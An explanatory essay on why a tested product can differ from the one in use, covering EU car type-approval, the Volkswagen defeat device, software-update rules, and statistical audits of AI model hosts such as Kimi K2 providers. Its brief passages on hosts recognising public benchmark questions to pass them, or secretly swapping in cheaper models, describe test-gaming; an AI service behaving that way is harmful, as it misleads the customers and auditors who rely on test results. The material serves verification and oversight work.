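# Design change and manufacturing variation as reasons why a tested product differs from the one in use

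## Two ways a product can differ from the one that was tested

A laboratory tests one kettle, or a few dozen, and the maker then sells a million. Testing them all is impractical because some tests destroy the kettle and the rest cost money, so the maker has to infer from the few tested how the others will perform. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) or outside evaluators test one saved version of a model before release, and the public then uses a product with the same name. In both cases, the test results apply to the product in use only to the extent that it matches the one tested.

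Under one of the procedures in the EU's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for European laws on product safety, an independent testing body examines a specimen "representative of the production envisaged". The specimen is representative only if the units on sale have the same design and the factory has built them to that design, and either condition can fail.

Production variation means unintended differences between copies made to the same design. Suppose a laboratory tests a kettle in January and finds that it switches itself off when the water boils. On one kettle in several thousand, a machine on the production line seats the thermostat badly, and that kettle boils dry. A design change is a deliberate change to what the product is meant to be, and it affects every copy made afterwards. Suppose the maker moves in March to a cheaper thermostat that tends to stick. Every kettle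 made from then on has that thermostat, even if it is built exactly to the new design, and the January report describes a product that the maker no longer sells.

(A test can also mislead when the match is perfect, because the laboratory never tried the conditions under which the kettle fails. That is a weakness of the test itself, and a separate subject.)

### The claim about factories and AI

The distinction suggests a contrast between factories and AI developers. No single author owns it, but in its strongest form it has two premises:

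- Industrial rules mainly guard against production variation. No factory can make two identical objects, so regulators rely on samples, batch checks and inspections of the production line.
- AI weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, copy exactly. If the model in use differs from the tested one, somebody must have changed the weights late, or changed the deployment configuration, meaning everything set around the weights in use.

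If both premises hold, an AI regulator borrowing from industry can omit unit sampling but should adopt whatever methods industry has for tracking changes.

The premise about copying predates today's AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applied it to ordinary software in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). The FDA reasoned that software quality depends primarily on design and development, because anyone can make thousands of copies of a program that work exactly like the original and can easily verify that they do. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the agency attributed 242 to software failures, and in 192 of those (79%) a change made after the software's first production and distribution had introduced the defect. The 79% is a share of software-related recalls, so it doesn't give a failure rate per change. The FDA advised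 developers to re-establish the validation of their software after any change, however small, and to retest unchanged parts that the change might have affected.

The premise about factories is harder to defend as it stands. Much of the EU's 2008 decision does concern production. For instance, testing bodies may draw samples of finished goods at random intervals to judge whether the manufacturing process stays within acceptable limits. Engineers and lawyers call the general duty to show that units coming off the line match the approved type "conformity of production", and the EU's 2018 regulation on vehicle approval requires carmakers to check their output while allowing for "variation of an industrial production". But the 2008 decision also requires a manufacturer to report modifications of an approved type that may affect its conformity, and each of these needs additional approval. Its article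 on manufacturers' general duties covers both subjects in consecutive sentences, first requiring makers to keep series production in conformity and then requiring them to take changes in design into account. The premise therefore depends on the word "mainly", and the wording of the law is not enough to decide whether that word is right, though evidence of how the rules work in particular industries might be.

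### What 59 passes prove

The arithmetic of sampling shows how different the two failures are. A buyer tests kettles drawn at random from a large consignment, and every one passes. If 5% of the consignment were faulty, each draw would have a 95% chance of passing, and *n* draws would all pass with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 draws and 0.048 for 59, and it would be lower if more of the kettles were faulty. After 59 passes and no failures, the buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the kettles are faulty.

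The trade magazine Quality Digest gives the general formula as *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of units to test, *C* is the confidence and *R* is the share of good units. Being 90% confident that 90% of units are good requires testing 22 units, while being 95% confident that 99% are good requires testing 299.

All of this assumes that the buyer draws at random from a single population. The test proves little if the maker hand-picks the 59 kettles, and it proves nothing about a fault that began in February if all 59 were made in January.

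The calculation for kettles does not apply to copies of a file that match bit for bit. Either all of the copies have a given fault or none does, so testing a second copy adds no information.

The number 59 is still useful when a program never varies, because its inputs do. Engineers in nuclear safety run the same simulation program 59 times on randomly drawn inputs and take the most extreme result as a limit. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of possible results lie within that limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the method as common in the industry and warn that its limits tend to be much too high, by about 41% in one of their test cases. A tester can apply the same method to an AI model by drawing 59 prompts at random from real traffic and grading the answers. If all are good, the share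 of bad answers in that traffic is below 5%, with 95% confidence. That is weak assurance for a service that receives a million prompts a day, because 5% would be 50,000 bad answers.

After a design change, the 59 passes alone provide no evidence about the new design, because the buyer drew the tested kettles from a population that does not include the new version. Anyone who applies the old result to the new design has to justify the assumption that the new version is no worse than the old one.

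Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much that premise is worth. Let *p* be the known probability that the old system fails when called upon, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability *c*, the new system fails at a rate of at most *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and in the worst case it fails every time. The expected failure probability of the new system is therefore at most

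*cp* + (1 − *c*).

If an old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the bound on the new system's failure probability stays at 0.001. At 99% confidence the bound rises to 0.011, and at 90% it is about 0.10, so almost everything the old system's record had established is lost. The bound is conservative, since few changes break a product completely, and tests of the new version would lower it. A longer record for the old version would not help much in these two cases, because most of the bound comes from doubt about whether the new version is worse.

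Discarding the old test record can be less cautious than keeping it. Suppose safety software must handle a set number of random demands without failure, and it fails partway. If the engineers fix the fault and start counting again from zero, they erase the failure from the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts Littlewood and Wright's 1997 result that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing.

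### The layers of a deployed AI system

When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the weights are only one part of what produces the answer.

| Layer | What it is | Does it copy exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the trained model, in a file | Yes, bit for bit |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits for each weight and each intermediate result | A file at lower precision also copies exactly, but it is a different file |
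| Serving stack | The hardware and software that run the weights and return answers | The software does; its results can shift with the hardware and the load |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message | Yes, as text, though the operator can edit it at any time |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other services that the model can call | Often not, since an outside service can change on its own |
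| Filters | Programs that block or rewrite questions or answers | Yes, as files, but operators set them differently |
| Routing | Rules that send each request to a particular model or server | The rules do, but two users may still reach different models |

The premise about copying holds for the weights. Developers call one saved state of the weights a snapshot (many sources say "checkpoint"). Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, a short code that in practice differs if any bit of the file differs, so two files with the same hash are identical. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the hash gives no information about how the developer produced the file, and that two training runs of the same procedure on the same machines end in different weights. Copies of the weights are therefore free of production variation only because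 the developer trains one model and copies it instead of training a new one for each customer.

Customers, however, often request a model by an alias, a name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it may change. They rarely choose a snapshot by its hash. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The paper uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but has no matching public disclosure.

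Quantization is also hard to classify. It means storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes it slightly. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the quantized model usually keeps the original's name. Quantization resembles a design change because somebody decided to do it. But if one hosting company quantizes the model and another does not, the change doesn't reach every copy, and a customer who compares the two companies sees something much more like production variation. The right term depends on whether "the design" means the weights alone or the whole system around them. Anyone who makes the claim in its strong form assumes that this boundary is already settled.

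The serving stack introduces variation that nobody chose. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers group incoming requests into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent questions at the same moment. The effect is usually small, and it matters most when the model gives two possible next words nearly equal probability. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran prompts alone and then in a batch of 50, with the same weights on the same processor, and the model's top choice of next word changed on 1.0% of them. Different serving programs produce larger differences. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that changing only the serving program moved benchmark scores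 by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

The remaining layers make up the deployment configuration: the system prompt, tools, filters, routing and settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how much work the model does before it answers. These files copy well enough, but operators can change them quickly and without touching the weights. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two imaginary medical services built on one model. One passes a question straight to the model and returns the first answer, while the other has the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. In the paper's notation, behaviour is *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* the surrounding software and *C* the context of use. A test of *M* alone does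 not measure the difference between the two services, although the second is plainly safer for a patient with an allergy.

### Four tools from industry

Manufacturers and their regulators have four tools for keeping a test result attached to the product in use.

Change control is a procedure for recording each change, judging its effect on the earlier approval, and deciding what the maker must retest. It covers only changes that somebody reports.

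A bridging study is a limited comparison of the old and new versions, meant to show that earlier test results still apply. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, it is a way to raise *c*, the confidence that the new version is no worse, without repeating every test.

Build identification is a label or hash that identifies one exact version of a product. An inspector can use it to check whether the version in use matches the one in the test report, as long as the label or hash covers every part that affects behaviour.

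Field sampling means testing units or responses taken from actual use instead of from the maker's test stock. It can catch both production variation and unreported design changes, but only after the product has reached its users.

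## Cars in Europe: checks on production and on software updates

The EU's system for approving cars uses all four of these tools in some form. It also includes extensive arrangements for inspecting factories, so if industrial rules mainly guard against production variation, that should be easy to see here.

EU Regulation 2018/858 on vehicle approval covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and their trailers. Under its central procedure, type-approval, a public authority in one member state certifies that a type of vehicle meets the legal requirements, and the maker can then sell vehicles of that type across the EU.

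### From the approved car to the production line

The maker applies with a folder of data, drawings and photographs that identify the type. It may apply to only one authority, and after a refusal it may not apply for the same type in another country. Laboratories designated by the authority then test vehicles "representative of the type to be approved". Where a test procedure allows a range of conditions, the laboratory may pick any value within the range. It can also demand access to the car's software and algorithms.

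For approval, the authority must be satisfied with the factory as well as the test result. Under the EU's annex on conformity of production, it assesses the maker's quality management, for which it may accept a certificate to a general standard such as ISO 9001. It then agrees a control plan with the maker for each approval, setting out which tests the maker will repeat during production and how often. If a sample fails one of these tests, the maker must take further samples and restore the production process.

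Once production is running, the authority mostly audits the maker's own checks. It must do this at least once every three years, and more often if it judges the risk high enough. During an audit, the inspector may pick samples at random and have them tested in the maker's laboratory or an independent one. The authority must also arrange its own tests on samples from the factory. The detailed rules on each subject set how often these tests happen, and where they don't, the minimum is again once every three years. A factory that makes 200,000 cars a year could build 600,000 between two visits, so the maker does most of the checking for badly built cars.

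Each car also comes with a certificate of conformity, in which the maker certifies that the car matches the approved type and met the rules in force when it was built. Since 5 July 2026, makers have had to supply the certificate as electronic data, and member states have had to let the public look it up by the vehicle's identification number. The certificate is a kind of build identification because it links an individual car to an approval, but it is the maker's own statement and doesn't record a test of that car. The authority verifies a "statistically relevant number" of vehicles and certificates, but the regulation doesn't specify the number.

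### One test for every 40,000 registrations

The regulation does set a minimum number of tests for cars already on the market. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which must work separately from the authority that grants approvals. Every year it must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 motor vehicles newly registered in the country the year before, with a minimum of five. If it carries out more than five, emissions tests must make up at least 20% of the required minimum. A country with 2 million new registrations in one year must therefore carry out at least 50 tests the next year, at least 10 of them on emissions.

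Fifty tests are far too few to monitor production variation. If the authority used all of them on randomly chosen cars of one model, and every car passed, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of cars of that model would fail. In practice it has to spread the tests over many models.

The same 50 tests are much better at finding design faults. If a factory fits a sensor badly in 1% of the cars of one model, a single test of that model has a 1% chance of picking a bad car. If the sensor is wrong by design, every car has the fault, and a single test will find it as long as the test creates the conditions in which the fault appears. Authorities can improve their chances by choosing models based on complaints, risk assessments and other groups' test results, all of which they must take into account under the regulation.

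### When the design changes

A carmaker must tell the approval authority without delay about any change in the particulars recorded in the approval file. The authority then decides among three outcomes:

- It issues a revision if the type still meets the requirements and no test needs repeating. The authority replaces the affected pages of the file, marked with the date and the nature of the change.
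- It issues an extension if the change calls for further tests, alters the approval certificate itself, or brings new legal requirements into play. The new certificate has a higher extension number and states the reason.
- It demands a new approval if the change goes beyond what an extension can cover.

This is full change control, and someone other than the maker decides. An extension can also involve something close to a bridging study, since the authority can ask for only the tests whose results the change puts in doubt. With a revision, the authority in effect assumes that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues found that doubting this assumption had serious consequences.

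The procedure depends on a report by the maker and covers only what the file records. The regulation provides for a review of cars and vans seven years after the last update to the file, but the authority need not repeat the original tests.

### Software updates after the sale

For most of the car's history, a design change affected only cars not yet built. A software update can change cars that people already own, years after the approval test and after the maker has signed their certificates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, said that manufacturers intended to use updates to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to vehicles already registered. According to the same presentation, updates were to be regulated to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval.

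The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which governments agree common rules for vehicles. Its *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force in January 2021, and the European Union has since made it a requirement for EU type-approval. The regulation covers software updates sent over the air and, as the software company itemis notes in *UNECE R156*, updates that a mechanic installs by cable.

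The regulation's main demand is that the maker run a software update management system, meaning a set of documented processes for preparing, judging and recording updates. The approval authority inspects these processes and issues a certificate with an expiry date. For each update, the maker must then assess whether

- entries in the approval file need to change,
- existing test results no longer cover the updated vehicle, and
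- any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval.

The maker must also keep a record of each update. The record must show which systems the update may affect, which of those have type-approval, and whether they still meet their requirements. It must also show whether the maker asked an authority to approve the update, and confirm that the update passed verification and validation. If an update affects the type-approval, the maker submits it to the authority, which may then have to extend the approval.

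The regulation also introduced a form of build identification, the RXSWIN, or "Rx Software Identification Number". The X stands for the number of the UN regulation that the software helps the car meet, so a car can have one RXSWIN for its brakes and another for its steering. According to Law Insider's *Rx Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) definition*, the maker assigns the RXSWIN to represent the software relevant to approval under that regulation. If an update to the braking software leads to an extension of the approval, the braking system needs a new RXSWIN.

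An update that does not affect the approval does not need a new RXSWIN. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run different software, if the maker has judged the differences irrelevant to the approval. A hash, which US election officials use to check the software on voting machines, would reveal any difference. The RXSWIN is more practical for an inspector who wants to know which approval applies, but its reliability depends on the maker's judgement. According to itemis, the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers, so an authority can ask for the full list.

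The original regulation let a maker omit the RXSWIN if it declared the car's software versions to the authority, updated the declaration with each new version, and made the versions readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. *UN R156* (2024), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, records an April 2024 proposal to make the number mandatory and let countries phase out new registrations of vehicles without it by 2028. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN forum adopted a new series of amendments in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. On one reading of the amended text, also on the site, a maker who updates registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN for every UN approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. According to the site, a UN working party was still reviewing proposals in 2026 to write software identification into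 the individual vehicle regulations.

The check on software updates is weakest at the first step, where the maker decides whether an update affects the approval at all. For physical parts, the maker reports any change in the recorded particulars and the authority decides what it means. If the maker wrongly decides that a software update does not affect the approval, it sends the authority no application, although an auditor could still find the record. Anyone writing rules on retesting AI systems after a change must also choose who makes this decision.

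### Volkswagen's diesels

The best-known failure of car approval came to light through a small project in the United States. It involved neither a badly built car nor a late change to the design. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on certain road routes gave off four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars sold in America compared. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, put the award at about $69,000.

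In May 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, which described tests of three cars, two rented and one from a private owner. They called the cars A, B and C to hide the makes. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU researchers help bust Volkswagen for pollution violations* later named them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team first scanned each car for fault codes and found none. They loaded portable measuring equipment into the cars and drove them over five routes in California: a motorway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's air regulator also ran cars A and B through the official test on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place.

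| Car | Treatment of nitrogen oxides | On the road, against the US limit | On the test bench (limit about 0.043 g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores the gases | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B (Volkswagen) | Injection of urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| C (BMW) | Injection of urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

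On the bench, then, the two Volkswagens emitted about half of the permitted amount or less.

The Volkswagen results are difficult to explain by hard driving or the normal gap between road and bench, although the BMW's result on the mountain road shows that hard driving alone can push a car over the limit. The Los Angeles city route followed, with small changes, the streets that engineers had once used to design the official test cycle. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions compared with a bench test that begins with a cold engine. The team had also compared its portable equipment with laboratory instruments. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km to Washington State and back, Car B met the limit on some stretches when cruising at a steady speed on flat motorway, but its average for extended highway driving was six times the limit.

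Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned that their conclusions held only for the three cars. California's regulator pursued the matter. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. Regulators call such equipment or software a "defeat device".

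Production checks had no chance of finding it. An inspector who checks conformity of production compares cars from the line with the approved type, and the cars from Volkswagen's line did match the specimen that had passed. They had the same engine and the same software, including the part that switched the controls. Another run of the official test would have given another low reading, and so would 59 runs on 59 cars. (In a legal sense the cars were not what the regulators thought they had approved, because Volkswagen had not disclosed the switching. But that is a gap between the design and its description, and no comparison of one car with another can expose it.)

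The road tests revealed the problem because they changed the conditions. Two Volkswagens were enough to rule out the most obvious production fault, a badly made catalyst, because it would have made them pollute on the rollers as well. Each car passed on the rollers and failed on the road, so variation between cars could not explain the difference.

Taking cars from the public and testing them in the usual way would not have been enough either. American rules already provided for in-use tests of cars with at least 50,000 miles on them. Thompson and colleagues explain that those tests took place on a chassis dynamometer, and that US law required road tests for heavy vehicles but not for ordinary cars. Such tests can find cars that have worn badly, but not software that makes a car perform well only on a test bench, because the tests are done on a bench.

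European officials were already working on road tests before the scandal broke. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) published a larger study of 15 diesel cars, driven for more than 140 hours over 97 trips. All but one of the bodies that supplied its European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was preparing to add real driving to type-approval. The preamble to the EU's 2018 regulation does not name Volkswagen, but it refers to "recent problems" that had shown the need for a fundamental revision. It also says that tests for defeat devices should be unpredictable and vary the physical conditions.

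The EU's regulation forbids makers to design vehicles that perform differently in tests and break the rules in normal use. It requires the European Commission to run its own laboratory and road tests, and any laboratory the Commission hires for them must not be the one that did the original approval test. Private owners can lend their cars for these tests. When an authority tests cars from the production line, it must now set any adjustable test value at random within the permitted range. Makers must also provide the settings needed to reproduce the original test, including to qualified third parties who ask for them.

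### How much of the regime concerns production

These rules have a separate annex on production. The authority must inspect the production arrangements before it grants any approval, and audits continue for as long as the factory makes the type. The 2018 revision made periodic audits mandatory. The regime would seem to be mainly about production variation if judged only by its scheduled inspections.

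The rest of the rules mainly concern design. The approval test judges a design, and production checks have no purpose until a design has passed. Revisions and extensions deal with design changes, as does almost everything in UN Regulation 156. The ban on test-dependent behaviour also concerns design, and the minimum of one market test per 40,000 registrations makes statistical sense only as a way of finding faults that many cars share. Under current law, then, the premise that industrial rules mainly guard against production variation is wrong for cars. It was closer to the truth before 2018, when the EU's framework for vehicle approval had no market surveillance provisions and no special rules for software updates, though it did have a procedure for extending an approval. The legal texts do not show how authorities divide their staff and money between the two tasks, and production might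 take up a larger share of working hours than of the legal articles.

Manufacturing variation and design change differ more clearly in how the authority learns about them. It can find manufacturing variation itself by visiting the factory and taking samples. For design changes, it depends first on the maker, who reports the change or, with software, decides whether there is anything to report. Tests on cars in use are the main check on a maker who doesn't report a change.

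That matters for the advice that AI regulators could omit unit sampling because copies of a model's weights are identical. The West Virginia team tested three cars from ordinary use, and two of them were enough to expose a fault in the design. A larger sample would have added little, but the team did need cars that the maker had not prepared for testing and a test that differed from the official one.

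## Open-weight models on many hosts: Kimi K2

A new car comes from the factory of the company that obtained the approval, but many AI models reach users through companies that didn't develop them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Hosting companies run the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each host can check its copy of the weights by comparing hashes. If the premise about copying is right, two hosts with the same weights should sell the same product unless one has deliberately changed something.

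The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and sells access to them through its API, so anyone can compare Moonshot's service with those of other hosts.

### One set of weights, two very different results

K2 is known for tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a web search with its search terms, and the surrounding software carries it out. Moonshot AI explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company released a benchmark of 4,000 requests that measures how well a host's version of K2 calls tools. On Moonshot's own API, K2 responded to 1,286 of the requests with a tool call, and every call was valid, meaning it fitted the tool's required format. On a faster version of the same service, K2 responded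 to 1,301 with a tool call, and again every call was valid.

An outside engineer then downloaded K2 and ran the benchmark on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer's account, reports that K2 attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. Moonshot's number of valid calls was about six times as high.

The faults were in the text that vLLM gave the model and in how vLLM read the model's replies. A language model receives a conversation as one string of text. A small program called the chat template, which comes with the weights, writes this string and inserts markers to show who is speaking.

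The most damaging fault was that prompts lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which K2 needs in order to reply. The template adds this marker only if vLLM passes it a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only options that the template function explicitly declares, and Moonshot's function accepted this one through a catch-all for undeclared options. vLLM therefore dropped the option without an error message. The prompt ended after the user's message, and K2 continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the cause by building the prompts separately and sending them to K2 in finished form, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then declared the option in its published files.

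Other prompts contained stray code in place of an empty text field. K2 may call a tool without writing any text, which leaves that field empty in the conversation history. vLLM converted the empty field into its standard internal format, a list holding one empty piece of text. The template handled only plain text, so it printed the list as code in the middle of the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

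vLLM also discarded some calls because of their labels. K2 is supposed to label each call in the form "functions.search:2". If a conversation contained calls from another system with labels like "search:0", K2 sometimes imitated them. vLLM's parser, the code that reads the model's output, split each label at the full stop, found none, and threw away a call that was otherwise correct. Moonshot's API rewrites old labels before K2 receives them, a step that the engineer's installation lacked.

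After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The engineer reports 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls in a table but 971 and 316 in the text, and does not explain the difference. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component called the "Enforcer", which restricts K2 to the tools in the request as it generates text. vLLM had no such component. Moonshot's perfect score therefore depended partly on software that was not in the download.

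The repaired installation and Moonshot's service also disagreed about when to call a tool. Of the calls K2 made on vLLM, 82% were for requests where Moonshot's service also made a call. Some disagreement is normal because a model picks its words partly at random. In EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes the K2 Thinking version of the benchmark, the rough pass mark for similarity to Moonshot's baseline is 0.73, where 1 is full agreement.

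vLLM's rule about undeclared options was deliberate, and Moonshot's template worked on Moonshot's servers, but the two did not work together. This fits the definition of production variation, because nobody decided to make K2 worse. Unlike a badly seated thermostat in a single kettle, the fault would have affected every customer of a host that used the same software with the same settings. A small test is enough to find such a fault. In 59 requests drawn at random from the benchmark, K2 would make about 19 valid calls on Moonshot's service and about 3 on the first vLLM installation. But the inspector has to send those requests to the faulty host, because tests on Moonshot's own API would not reveal the fault.

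### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot AI widened its benchmark in 2026. According to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced many of these reports to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. It fixed those settings on its own API, then noticed a large gap between its service and a third party's on another benchmark. It tested a range of hosts and found that such gaps were widespread.

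Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside a later model, Kimi K2.6. The verifier is a set of six checks chosen to expose particular faults in a host's installation.

| Check | What it tests | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the service enforces the required settings | Wrong or ignored settings; a host must pass this before the other checks begin |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | Gross faults in image handling |
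| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Bugs in the memory that stores intermediate results, and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | When K2 calls a tool, and in what format | Faults like those on vLLM |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures in longer work with tools |

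Moonshot publishes its own API's scores for comparison, such as 98.4 on the mathematics test. A full run of the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Outsiders can't run all of them, because Moonshot has not released the programming check, which depends on a separate sandbox. The company gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test their installations before release. It also works on fixes with the developers of vLLM and two similar programs, and plans a public leaderboard of hosts.

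This is a form of field sampling, since the checks measure the service a customer would buy. It is much weaker than market surveillance of cars, because Moonshot competes for customers with the hosts it grades and cannot order them to fix anything. Most of the checks are public, so a dishonest host could recognise the questions and handle them with special care, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected the official emissions test. Moonshot does not report that any host has done this. The six checks also measure only competence, so a host could pass all of them with a version of K2 that had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

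### Comparing a host's answers with the reference weights

Customers who don't want to rely on a public benchmark can test a host with their own prompts. They run the published weights on a computer they trust, send the same prompts to the host, and compare the two sets of answers. Models choose words partly at random, so even two correct installations will give different answers, and the comparison has to be statistical. Its quality depends on how often it flags a host that runs the right model (its false-alarm rate) and how often it flags one that doesn't (its power).

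Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out an early version. Their test collects about ten answers per prompt from each side and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If *k* is this similarity, the test statistic is

mean *k* within the reference answers + mean *k* within the host's answers − 2 × mean *k* between the two groups.

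The statistic has an expected value of zero when both sides run the same model. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time to see how large a value chance could produce. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text).

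In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights at either of two accepted precisions. Some were as far from the reference as a different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show that 11 hosts sold a worse product, because the measured distance correlated only moderately with differences in programming accuracy.

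Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced requests to one per prompt, which lets a tester use ordinary questions that a host would find hard to recognise as an audit. The tester generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference weights, adds the host's answer, and ranks all 101 by how improbable their words are under the reference model. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the host's ranks bunch together over 100 prompts, that is evidence of a different model.

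At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test's power against 4-bit versions of three models was 0.39 to 0.64, averaged over every share of requests that a host might send to the quantized version. Against 8-bit versions it was only 0.05 to 0.13, so the test could hardly distinguish them from the originals. On live services, the test flagged a small Llama model at two hosts in at least 96% of trials.

The older test flagged one host's Mistral model in every trial, while the new one mostly passed it. Zhu and colleagues found that the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the older test flagged the model in 21% of trials. A statistical test can therefore detect a real difference between two services that doesn't matter to anyone.

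Honest hosts also differ in ways that do affect the text. They choose different temperatures, penalise repetition to different degrees, and add their own system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built their test around this problem. For each answer it calculates

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²,

where the sums run over the answer's tokens, *s* is how surprising the claimed model finds a token, *H* is the surprise it would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise. A change of temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first picks the temperature that brings them closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. An answer from a different model is more likely to remain in this group. The alarm threshold is high enough to tolerate 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use.

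Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short probe. Each endpoint's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They also simulated hosts that secretly sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It was zero in one of the other three, because the substitute was the previous release of the same model and its long answers looked normal. When the team adapted the two older tests to accept the same honest configurations, both had zero power against a 10% substitution in the main comparisons.

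The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which differences the test tolerates. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list of tolerated differences, the rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one group of tests.

There are cheaper tests for routine monitoring. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and one answered 42 every time. The pattern of answers to ten such tasks in four languages serves as a fingerprint. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with 240 requests costs a few cents at most. If the reference fingerprint comes from another host, the chance that a genuine match looks closer to it than an impostor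 falls from 97% to 88%.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model. In ten of them, the two hosts' fingerprints differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He lists harmless explanations, such as updated weights or authorised quantization, and accuses no host of fraud.

A customer who only wants to know whether a service has changed since last month doesn't need the reference weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's top choices for the next token are tied. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, which makes these prompts sensitive tests for change. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones, but because it only detects changes, it would miss a fault that had been present since the host's first day of service.

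### Quantization by someone other than the tester

Researchers disagree on whether an auditor should flag a host for quantizing a model. Gao and colleagues treated undisclosed quantization as a departure from the reference. Mei and colleagues included some 4-bit weights among the configurations their test tolerates, but analysed hosts that serve 4-bit weights separately from the plainly honest ones. Their test flagged the 4-bit hosts in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers.

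The developer ran the safety tests on the original model, but a host or a volunteer often makes the quantized version. Unlike a carmaker, someone who changes open weights usually has no authority to report to, and hosts do not always disclose the precision they use.

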